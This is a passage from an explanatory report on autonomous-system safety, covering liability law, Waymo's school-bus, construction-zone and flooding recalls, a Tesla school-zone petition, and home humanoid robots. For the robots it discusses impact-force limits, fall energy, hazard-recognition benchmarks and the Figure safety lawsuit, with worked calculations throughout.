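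The Act also makes it a crime for the responsible company to give false or incomplete safety information to the authorities, which would cover conduct like Cruise's. But Parliament left the details to later regulations and the statement of principles. The government planned to allow small driverless taxi and bus pilots from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Until the principles are final, "careful and competent" sets a general aim but no numerical threshold.

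Many other countries, including those of the European Union, approve vehicle types before sale and share technical rules through the United Nations. One of these rules, Regulation 157, covers only lane keeping on motorway-type roads, a much narrower task than a robotaxi's. A UN working party has drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems and submitted it for a vote in June 2026 by the forum that adopts vehicle rules. The draft requires a manufacturer to have a safety case and an audited safety management system, and to show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk.

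Approval before sale keeps some bad designs off the road and lets an outsider ask for evidence while the company still has a strong reason to provide it. It can also delay good designs, and an approval can go out of date with the next software update. The American system is faster, but a serious weakness may go undiscovered until it injures someone. When a developer chooses its own definition of safe, some outside review before launch seems worth the delay, especially if it starts with a small fleet.

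### Who pays after a crash

Courts decide what is acceptably safe case by case, when victims sue. In an American product liability case, the victim generally has to prove that the car was defective, often by showing that a safer design was feasible. If a neural network drives the car, this may require paying experts to examine software logs and training data, which could cost more than a minor injury claim is worth.

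Some lawyers and engineers would instead treat the software as a "computer driver" and hold it to the same negligence standard as a human, with the manufacturer paying any damages. The victim would only have to show that the car had driven in a way a reasonable person would not. Koopman and Widen give the example of a car that ignores a stop sign and hits a pedestrian it failed to detect. Under a negligence standard, it wouldn't matter why the detector missed her, or whether rolling through stop signs reduced crashes on average.

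The human-driver standard is simpler and cheaper for ordinary traffic mistakes. But if a car hits someone in the dark whom no human could have seen, that standard could excuse it even if its lidar should have easily detected the person. Product liability is better suited to that case, so victims would benefit from having both options.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes defect claims easier to bring. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. Victims don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises later from an update, or from its failure to supply a safety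 update.

Under a 2018 British law, when an automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to wait for the two companies to resolve a dispute about the software.

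## Keeping a system safe after deployment: monitoring, updates and recalls

Self-driving cars in a fleet share their software, so a fault in one car is usually present in thousands, and compensating a victim doesn't stop another car from making the same mistake. A software update can reach the whole fleet within days, much faster than garages could replace a faulty part. Finding out whether the update worked is harder, and regulators are now questioning two fixes that Waymo installed in 2025 and 2026.

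### From a warning sign to a new release

Monitoring staff notice a problem. Engineers then look for its cause, change the software, test the new version and release it to a few cars before the rest, and monitoring starts again. To make problems easier to notice, UL 4600, the safety-case standard, has companies track safety performance indicators. An indicator is a measured quantity whose breach shows that a claim in the safety case is false. Some invented examples:

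| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The car waits until a school bus switches off its red lights | Departures while the lights are flashing | 1 per 10,000 encounters |
| The car sees pedestrians early enough to slow gently | Hard braking for a pedestrian | 1 per 5,000 miles |
| Remote assistants answer promptly | Requests that wait more than 30 seconds | 1 in 1,000 |
| The car keeps out of closed lanes | Entries into a coned-off lane | None |

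A fleet can breach any of these limits without a crash, so the indicators can warn of a problem long before the injury figures do. They also produce false alarms. If a fleet normally has two departures a month, six in one month would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time, and the team should investigate. A team that watches 100 indicators this way can expect one or two false alarms a month.

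A self-driving car's logs can omit a traffic violation because the software misidentified what it saw. If it mistakes a school bus for a lorry, it records no school-bus encounter and therefore no violation. Developers also need evidence from outside the software, such as police tickets, complaints, bus cameras and human review of random video samples.

Regulators have less information about deployed systems than developers do. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required operators to report crashes. The order doesn't cover cases where a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, because no crash has occurred. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the reason for the agency's first investigation of the problem.

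### How a fix can cause a new fault

Retraining a network to correct one behaviour can alter others because the behaviours share parameters. For example, a tiny planner might decide whether a stopped car should move off by adding $a$ points if a bus is waiting for the car to get out of the way and subtracting 2 if red lights are flashing. The car moves off when the total exceeds 1.5.

| Situation | Score with $a = 1$ | Score with $a = 4$ |
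|---|---|---|
| City bus waiting | 1: stays and blocks the bus | 4: moves out of the way |
| School bus waiting, red lights flashing | −1: stays | 2: drives off |

Retraining this planner on recordings of blocked city buses might raise $a$ from 1 to 4. That would fix the problem the developers were working on but create a worse one. A real network has millions of parameters, and nobody can tell by inspecting them which behaviours each one affects.

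Regression testing means rerunning old tests on new software to find anything that has got worse. Suppose the old version passes 9,900 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one passes 9,930. The gain could come from 70 repaired scenarios and 40 newly broken ones, so the team should examine those 40 before releasing the new version. The tests can still miss faults in behaviour that no one thought to test.

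In a staged release, a small part of the fleet gets the new version first, and the team compares those cars' indicators with the rest of the fleet's. This comparison can easily miss failures in rare situations. A trial in July, when schools are closed, would not show how the new version handles stopped school buses. Even when schools are open, if 100 cars in the trial each meet a stopped school bus once a week and the new version fails in 1 percent of encounters, there is a 37 percent chance that a week will pass without a failure.

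### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station aired video of a Waymo car driving around one. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, reasoning that a fleet covering about two million miles a week had probably done this more than once.

Waymo was already investigating the problem. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the problem to a software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the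 bus's way, and the older feature then made the car drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

Field monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. In October engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule, and the company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 related citations. Waymo says that no car hit anyone or anything in these incidents.

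The monitoring worked reasonably well, since it found the behaviour before any injury occurred. The response took longer, with eight weeks of term time passing between the first known case and the last car's update. Returning to the previous release might have been quicker, but it would have brought back whatever faults the August release had corrected.

Waymo could also have kept its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. The Austin school district asked it to do this in a letter that cited 19 violations, and NHTSA emailed Waymo on 24 November to ask whether it would agree (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo had said its software was up to date (The Robot Report). In one case, the student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road (Michigan Public, 2025). The district concluded that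 the updates were "clearly not working as intended" (quoted in Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*).

On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, and all of them already had the new software. Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* that the company believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance", a weaker claim than that the cars now stop every time. The NTSB began a separate investigation in January 2026.

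NHTSA reopened the issue on 6 November 2026 with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. A recall query is an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was fully installed. The agency has not found that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) says that the agency's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential.

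Without that count, "most" is hard to interpret, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while schools have been open for roughly nine months since. If there had been 40 incidents before the fix and 63 after it, most would have come afterwards, even though the monthly rate had fallen from 20 to 7. A fall like that would mean that the update helped but left a dangerous behaviour in place.

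The later incidents may have other causes. The remedy stops the car from prioritizing the bus's progress over the requirement that the car wait. It can't correct wrong information about the bus from a remote assistant, which the NTSB found a car had received in one case.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is mildly encouraging, but a citation requires someone to record the violation and an authority to pursue it, and schools were closed for part of the period. The share of encounters in which a vehicle departed while the lights were flashing would be much better evidence, and Waymo could calculate most of it from its own logs.

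Nobody was hurt, but the violations form a risk hot spot, which is a pattern of incidents that share a cause, a setting or a group of victims.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Press reports cover the events of November, and Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the company's account of events up to the end of June.

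| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars in Phoenix drive past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. |
| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee begins reviewing them and restricts freeway driving until the company improves its response to closures. |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction. |
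| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again. |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 vehicles. |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software and, from 25 June, begins returning to freeways. |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. |
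| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide. |

(Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the return to July, by which time every car had the new software.)

The April and May incidents were different failures. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise signs closing a ramp, while in the Bay Area they crossed a line of cones from the next lane. Waymo attributes the May incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Better handling of ramp closures would not have prevented those incidents.

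The "and/or" covers two problems that need different tests. One is a planning problem, where the car recognises the cones but crosses them anyway, and the other is a perception problem, where it never recognises the construction zone. A team that doesn't know how many of the seven cars had each problem can't be sure it has fixed both.

Waymo's first recall report, filed on 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms. In the amended version of 2 July, Waymo says that the updated software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned closures and gave remote assistants more ability to help. Slowing down is a sensible fallback because it limits the harm after the car has made a mistake, but it works only if the car detects the construction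 zone.

The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on 5 November. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, whereas cars with the same software are likely to misread the same cones in the same way. But when one car ends up among construction workers, the operator can close that stretch of road to the rest of the fleet. Either Waymo had no such arrangement working on 5 November or the three cars arrived too close together for it to help.

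California's DMV called Waymo's freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions. CBS also interviewed Elliot Slade, a passenger whose car sped up as it approached a construction zone in May, and police ended up chasing it.

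Waymo said the recent construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported that the company was continuing freeway tests with trained specialists at the wheel. Waymo also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). That is hard to accept when 16 known incursions happened on four days and Waymo tried twice to fix the problem between them. Waymo could make a better case by publishing how many closures its cars had encountered and handled correctly.

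Koopman, quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), welcomed the ban as firmer than earlier responses. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said that automated cars remain safer than human drivers but often fail to understand context. Both can be right, because the ban leaves Waymo's service on city streets running, and nearly all of the company's good safety record comes from that service. As of 18 November, the DMV had not said when it would decide whether to reopen the freeways.

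### Flooded roads

Waymo responded to a flooding hazard by restricting where its cars could go before it had a software fix. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but still drove in. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company narrowed the operational design domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads likely to flood. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles.

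A restriction like this takes effect at once and doesn't require anyone to prove that a network has learned something new, but it depends on an accurate forecast. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the restrictions had missed some flooded streets. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

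### What it takes to verify a fix

Suppose Waymo wants to show that its cars now fail to wait for a school bus in fewer than 1 percent of encounters. By the rule of three, about 300 encounters without a failure are enough for 95 percent confidence. The requirement grows quickly with a stricter target or a single failure:

| Failure rate to rule out | Encounters needed with no failure | Encounters needed with one failure |
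|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,500 |

A failure rate just under 1 percent would be too high. Suppose 3,000 cars each meet a stopped school bus once every ten school days, for a total of 300 encounters a day. A 1 percent failure rate would mean three violations a day, or 540 in a school year of 180 days. To expect fewer than one violation a year, the fleet would need a rate below 1 in 54,000. Demonstrating that rate on the road would take 162,000 encounters without a violation, or three school years, and Waymo would have replaced the software many times by then.

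The fleet could collect its first 300 encounters in a day, but doing so would test the fix on children. If the update had not worked at all and the cars still failed in, say, 5 percent of encounters, they would drive past a bus about 15 times that day. The early evidence should therefore come from tests that put nobody at risk.

Recordings are the cheapest source of evidence about new software. A company can replay every school-bus encounter its fleet has logged and check what the new software would have done. Replayed traffic can't react to the car, but that matters less here because the correct behaviour is to stay still. The new software can also run in "shadow mode" on cars in service, receiving live sensor data while the old software or a human driver controls the vehicle. Engineers count how often it would have moved off.

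A closed track adds real brakes and sensors. With a hired school bus and dummies, 300 five-minute runs would take 25 hours. But runs past the same bus in the same spot are far from independent, so the team has to vary the light, the road layout, the traffic and the position of the bus. Each run also has to continue after the car first slows or stops. Waymo's cars often did that correctly and then set off too soon, so a test that ended when the car stopped would have passed the faulty software.

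After that, cars with safety drivers can meet real buses, provided that a second person or a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. Driverless cars should come last, starting with a few cars and a rule for withdrawing them after a failure. Counting successes takes even more care in construction zones. If 30 cars pass the same closure in one night without entering it, that is closer to one success than to 30.

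### Tesla and school-zone speed limits

NHTSA is also considering whether Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast near schools. It received a petition on 23 September and began evaluating it on 9 October, according to its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The petition covers an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles. The agency lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes or injuries. Infobae reports in *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite de velocidad frente a escuelas* (2026) that the agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open an investigation.

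The Tesla case is at a much earlier stage than Waymo's. Waymo has acknowledged a defect, named its cause and given a date for the fix, and federal investigators are now checking the result. The claims against Tesla are still only allegations, and four reports are too few to show how common the behaviour is. Infobae notes that Tesla doesn't disclose how many robotaxis it operates.

However, speeding should be easier to investigate than passing a school bus. A car records its speed and position continuously, so Tesla could compare every trip through an active school zone with the posted limit. If 1,000 cars each pass through one such zone a day, the company would have 300 trips to check in less than a day. A fix should also be easier to verify, because a simple checker can cap the car's speed. Knowing when the limit applies is harder, since some school zones are active only while a light flashes.

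### Recalls for faults that are behaviours

Recall law developed around defective parts. A manufacturer identifies the affected cars, writes to their owners and replaces the part, and progress is measured largely by how many cars have come in for repair. Replacing a cracked brake hose with a sound one is nearly certain to fix the problem. Waymo's school-bus recall had reached 100 percent of the cars before the company filed it, but a year later NHTSA was still asking whether the cars stopped for school buses.

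Robotaxi recalls can therefore look like paperwork. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed in May 2025, concerned software from before a release of November 2024. Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires* reports that Waymo supports further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that companies can update over time. The company has a point, because letters to owners serve no purpose when it owns every car. (Medical regulators have found another way to handle updates, by approving some planned software changes in advance.)

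The filings are still valuable because they are the main public source for why Waymo's cars passed school buses and drove into construction zones, and because they commit the company to an explanation that investigators can check. But they contain very little information about whether the remedy works. In the school-bus filing, Waymo mentions "successful validation" but not how many encounters it tested, how many the new software failed, or how often the old software had failed in the same tests.

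NHTSA could ask for those three numbers in every recall that concerns driving behaviour, and for a follow-up report after a set number of encounters on the road. It could also define the defect as the behaviour, such as passing a stopped school bus, rather than as one cause of it. The recall would then stay open if the company removed one cause and left another.

The two regulators also place the burden of proof differently. Waymo's cars keep driving past schools during the federal recall query, while NHTSA tries to establish whether the fix was adequate. California's ban keeps the cars off the freeways until Waymo shows that its fix works. California's approach seems better when a first fix has failed and the company can restrict driving on just one type of road or during a few hours of the day, because the company has data that the people at risk lack.

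## Robots in the home

A family can run a robot in its kitchen without the state's permission, so safety there depends much more on how the maker designs and tests the machine than it does with robotaxis. A robotaxi company needs the state's permission to operate, which is why California could take Waymo off its freeways.

### What home robots do on their own

Most robots in homes are vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, which do one job close to the ground. Some now do slightly more. In 2025 the Chinese company Roborock began selling a vacuum cleaner with an arm that picks up socks and other objects weighing up to 300 grams. Humanoid robots could do a much wider range of chores, but few families have one. Since 2025 another Chinese company, Unitree, has offered a small humanoid starting at about $5,900, mainly to developers and enthusiasts.

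The best-known humanoid for housework is NEO, made by the Californian company 1X. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) offered it for $20,000, or $499 a month, and said it would open doors, fetch things and switch off lights on its own from the first day. 1X booked 10,000 orders in five days, according to its *NEO Factory* (2026), but in April 2026 it was still giving priority to its own staff, who were testing the robots in their homes. It promised to begin customer deliveries before the end of the year. In the autumn, Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reported that an order required only a refundable $200 deposit, and described the delivery dates as plans, not evidence of widespread use.

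Figure, a rival Californian company, does not yet sell a home robot. In September 2026 it published results from 30 homes that its robot had never been in before, where it tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. The robot completed 56 percent of the trials, compared with 9 percent for a version that had not first been trained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the company's figures have not been independently reviewed. They also don't show what happened in the other 44 percent of trials. The completion rate counts a harmless failure, such as a half-folded towel, the same as a dangerous one, such as the robot tripping over a cat.

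### What remote operators do

If NEO hasn't learned a chore, its owner can book a session with a "1X Expert", an employee who controls the robot through a virtual-reality headset. Smartmania's Czech account, *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, describes an early press trial in which NEO took more than a minute to fetch water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person controlled all of these movements, so the trial showed what the robot's body could do under human control but very little about its software.

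The operator can connect only after the owner schedules the session and then admits them, and rings of light on the robot's head change colour while someone is in control. Owners can mark rooms as off limits, and 1X promises to blur people in the video. 1X also blocks cooking at first, which is a sensible limit on the operational design domain. However, owners can steer the robot themselves from anywhere in the world, and they may have no training.

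A home-robot operator has much more direct control than a robotaxi's remote assistant. If video takes 150 milliseconds to reach the operator and the command takes another 150 to return, a hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 30 centimetres in that time, and further while the operator reacts. Limits on force and speed therefore have to run on the robot, where they also keep working if the Wi-Fi fails. 1X says NEO's onboard computer handles safety-critical functions, but doesn't explain which ones or how it tested them.

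### How hard a robot may hit someone

Robots that share a kitchen with people will sometimes bump into them. Limits on this contact usually come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work beside people. ISO has since moved those limits into ISO 10218-2, the 2025 standard for industrial robot applications, but makers still cite the older specification. For example, the Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) says it follows that specification in designing its factory humanoid.

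The specification sets a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each part of the body, based largely on when adults begin to feel pain. For the chest, the force limit is 140 newtons if the robot pins the person against something and 280 newtons for a brief bump in which the person can move away.

To turn a force into a speed, the specification treats the body part as a mass on a spring. On impact, the energy of the relative motion compresses the spring:

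$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $k$ is the stiffness of the body part, $m_H$ is its effective mass, and $m_R$ is the robot's effective mass. For an arm, $m_R$ is half the mass of the moving parts plus the mass of whatever the hand is carrying.

Suppose an arm with 6 kg of moving parts carries a 1 kg jug, so that $m_R$ is 4 kg. The specification gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. The combined mass $\mu$ is then 3.64 kg, and the highest permitted speed is 280 / √(3.64 × 25,000), or about 0.93 metres per second. The same formula gives a rough limit for a robot that walks into someone, if its whole body counts as one rigid mass:

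| What hits the chest | Robot's effective mass | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Arm carrying a jug | 4 kg | 0.93 m/s |
| Whole 30 kg robot | 30 kg | 0.43 m/s |
| Whole robot carrying a 25 kg box | 55 kg | 0.37 m/s |

NEO weighs 30 kg and can carry 25 kg, so the lower rows of the table are realistic, although its soft covering should reduce the force. People normally walk at about 1.4 metres per second, so a robot that kept to these limits would seem slow, and its maker would be under pressure to speed it up.

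Pressure is often the stricter limit. If the corner of a plate the robot is holding touches the breastbone over a tenth of a square centimetre, the pressure limit allows a force of about 24 newtons, and the highest permitted speed falls to 0.08 metres per second. No useful speed is safe with a knife pointing forwards. A robot therefore needs to detect what it is holding as well as how fast it is moving.

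The limits also assume adult workers. The specification does not double its limits for brief blows to the skull or face, because a robot at work should not hit people there. But in a home, a toddler's head is at about the height of a humanoid's hands. Makers need separate limits for children and frail people, and pain measurements from healthy adults are a poor basis for those limits.

### A robot that falls when it stops

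An ordinary factory robot has an emergency stop that cuts the power. The robot then stays in place because its base is bolted to the floor and brakes hold its joints. A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints, so it collapses when it loses power.

The energy released is roughly the robot's weight multiplied by the drop of its centre of mass. NEO is 168 cm tall. If its centre of mass is halfway up, the energy is at most

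$$E = mgh = 30 \times 9.81 \times 0.84 \approx 247 \text{ joules}$$

The permitted bump to the chest in the example above has an energy of $F^2/2k$, or about 1.6 joules. Even 1 percent of the fall's energy would exceed that limit if it went into a person's chest. If a robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. A 70 kg robot of the same height would release nearly 580 joules. Low weight is therefore one of NEO's most valuable safety features, and padding helps by spreading the impact, but neither brings a fall close to the contact limits.

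The designer needs another way to stop the robot. It could freeze while still balancing, or lower itself into a crouch before the power goes off. Both depend on motors, sensors and balance software that may themselves have failed. A rigid pole of NEO's height, starting from a 2-degree lean, takes about a second and a half to reach the floor, so a backup controller would have to take over almost immediately. The robot should also avoid working where a fall would do the most harm, such as beside a cot or at the top of the stairs.

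A wide, heavy base on wheels removes most of the risk that a robot will fall over. Embodied AI chose wheels for its factory robot because they are more stable than legs on flat floors. The main argument for legs is that homes have steps and thresholds, but a wheeled robot that stays on one floor seems a much better first product for a family with small children.

### Standards that only partly fit

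The existing rules cover parts of this problem:

| Rule | State | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | A draft revision widens the 2014 edition from personal care robots to service robots. | How to show that a learned model recognises household dangers |
| ISO 25785-1 | Experts were working on a draft in 2025. | It concerns industrial robots that balance actively, not robots in homes. |
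| EU Machinery Regulation | It applies from 20 January 2027. | How far it reaches learned software that has no formal safety function |

The European regulation requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" if they perform safety functions. A maker could argue that its vision-language-action model (VLA) only proposes movements, while a conventional checker performs the safety function. Accepting this argument would reward a good design, but it could also mean that nobody outside the company examines whether the model would propose putting a power bank on a hot stove.

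### Hazards that need common sense

Whether a robot's movement is dangerous depends on the combination of object, person and place, so engineers can't remove the danger by banning a movement. A robot could use the same gentle movement to hand a baby a toy or a knife. The instruction "Put this on the counter" is safe for a phone in the hall, but dangerous in the kitchen if the nearest flat surface is a lit hob.

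Google DeepMind has produced a series of tests for this kind of judgement, named after Isaac Asimov. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first and also generated written rules for robots from examples of undesirable situations. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second, which is based partly on reports from American emergency departments. In one case, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the most likely injury, rate its severity, and judge whether a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would help.

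The benchmark has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos, and 164 images paired with a physical limit such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg." Five people labelled each written scenario and video, and the researchers dropped cases on which the labellers disagreed too much. Dropping these cases makes the scoring more reliable but probably removes some of the situations that would be hardest for a real robot.

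| Task | Result for models of September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury from text | 92.3% correct, averaged over three leading models |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | 74% correct for the best models |
| Find the last moment to prevent an injury in a video | Within half a second in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Point only to objects that respect the robot's limits | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

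The models were much better at describing danger than at acting on it. Accuracy at recognising risks fell by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5 when the input was a video instead of a written description. A half-second delay matters because a toddler running at 1.5 metres per second covers 75 centimetres in that time. Smaller models, the ones likely to fit on a robot, generally did worse.

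These scores are more than a year old, and newer models may do much better. Jindal and colleagues also found that models made fewer errors when allowed to reason for longer, and that further training on physical limits made their own models better than all the others at respecting those limits. Google has an advantage on this test, though, because it used Gemini 2.5 Pro to help write the scenarios and its own software to make the videos. Gemini's accuracy fell the least from text to video. In July 2026 Google released Gemini Robotics 2 along with a third test, ASIMOV-Agentic. *ARC* (2026) calls that test necessary but insufficient, because it does not establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

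### When a more skilful robot is more dangerous

In the second ASIMOV benchmark, models answer questions or point at pictures, but don't move a robot. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests models that control a robot arm, using pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movement. The safe task might be to put a power bank on a tray, and the dangerous one to put it on a cooktop. The pairs separate two reasons a robot might not cause harm. A robot that fails both tasks may be clumsy, while one that completes only the safe task may have understood the danger.

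The team trained four VLAs on safe examples only and ran them on ten of these pairs in simulation. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones. For one model, π0, success at a safe pouring task rose from 0 to 24 percent during training, and success at pouring onto electronics rose from 0 to 18 percent.

Early safety results from home robots can be misleading. A robot that can finish only 9 percent of its chores will also fail to carry out most of the dangerous instructions it receives, and its maker could mistake those failures for good judgement. The same robot may cause more harm after an update raises its success rate. Chen and colleagues address this by recording how close the robot's arm came to causing harm, so a robot that drops a power bank just above a cooktop doesn't get credit for refusing.

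The study also tested two remedies. One used a separate vision-language model to check the scene about every 20 steps and freeze the arm if it detected a danger. This failed when the checking model did not recognize the danger. The other added refusal examples to the training data, but the robot tended to learn superficial cues, which failed when the safe and dangerous versions of a task looked or sounded alike. The same problem appeared on a real arm in five pairs of tasks. These tests used a single arm at a fixed table, a much simpler setting than a walking robot in a house with children.

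*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, reports similar weaknesses. In one benchmark it cites, leading systems did not reliably refuse to put bread on a stove and turn the stove on. In another, they noticed hazards but failed to plan safely around them. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) uses 438 simulated or generated cases to test whether a model watching a robot can detect an unsafe action as it happens. *CAPSafe* (2026) tests how language models judge a household action before the robot takes it. Both tests are useful for finding models that should not control a robot, but passing them is weak evidence that a robot will be safe, because a model can recognise a hazard in a test and still move the robot's arm towards it.

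### The Figure lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claims that Figure fired him days after he raised concerns and had rejected some of his safety proposals because it wanted to get a humanoid to market quickly.

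Gruendel alleges that impact tests on Figure's F.02 robot produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). He also says a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door, though reports differ on whether it was a quarter or three quarters of an inch deep. He further claims that Figure, in the month it closed a large funding round, "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to prospective investors (Thubron, *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*).

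Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are falsehoods, which it will discredit in court.

Figure has not published the test results, which would be easy to interpret because they could be compared with known forces. Breaking a skull typically takes thousands of newtons, while ISO/TS 15066 limits force on the forehead to 130 newtons. A strong motor doesn't by itself make a robot unsafe, since an independent limit might keep the robot from using that strength near people. Safety therefore depends largely on whether the tested robot had such a limit and whether it worked. Figure's earlier robots at a BMW factory had additional barriers and partitions around them, but a family can't put these around a robot that is supposed to hand people things.

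### Injuries and security flaws

Most documented injuries from home robots involve machines much simpler than humanoids. In 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. The injury didn't require a malfunction, because the robot was cleaning the floor as intended. Few humanoids are in use in homes, so the lack of a similar injury record for them is weak evidence that they are safe.

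Intruders can also take control of robots. In 2024, strangers hacked Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities, drove them around and shouted abuse through their speakers. A year later, security researchers disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of several Unitree robots that let someone nearby take full control, and an infected robot could spread the attack to others in range. A hacked vacuum cleaner is mainly a threat to privacy, but the same access to a humanoid would let a stranger handle objects in the house.

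Remote operation makes this harder to prevent because the robot must accept outside commands. A maker can require the owner's approval for each session, as 1X does, but should also keep the force and speed limits where no remote user can change them. A physical switch that disconnects the robot from the network would also help, if the robot can still balance while offline.

### Why a safety record is hard to build

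Nobody has injury rates for housework comparable to the human crash rates used to judge Waymo. Jindal and colleagues cite 62 million injuries in the United States in 2023 and say that homes typically account for over half of preventable deaths. Those figures don't show how many people get hurt per hour of folding laundry or carrying pans. Choosing the right comparison is also hard, because a robot may do a chore that would otherwise have gone undone.

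There isn't enough public data to calculate an accident rate for home robots. Makers don't routinely publish hours of use, and NHTSA's crash-reporting order has no equivalent for home robots. American companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard, and European rules require makers to report accidents that cause death or serious harm, but these reports can't be turned into a rate without hours of use. Hours under software control would also need to be counted separately from hours under human control, because otherwise a good operator could make poor software look safe.

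If a home robot seriously injured someone once in a million hours, 10,000 robots each working four hours a day would cause about 15 serious injuries a year. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate would take 3 million hours without such an injury. The full fleet would log those hours in 75 days, but a trial in 100 employees' homes would need more than 20 years.

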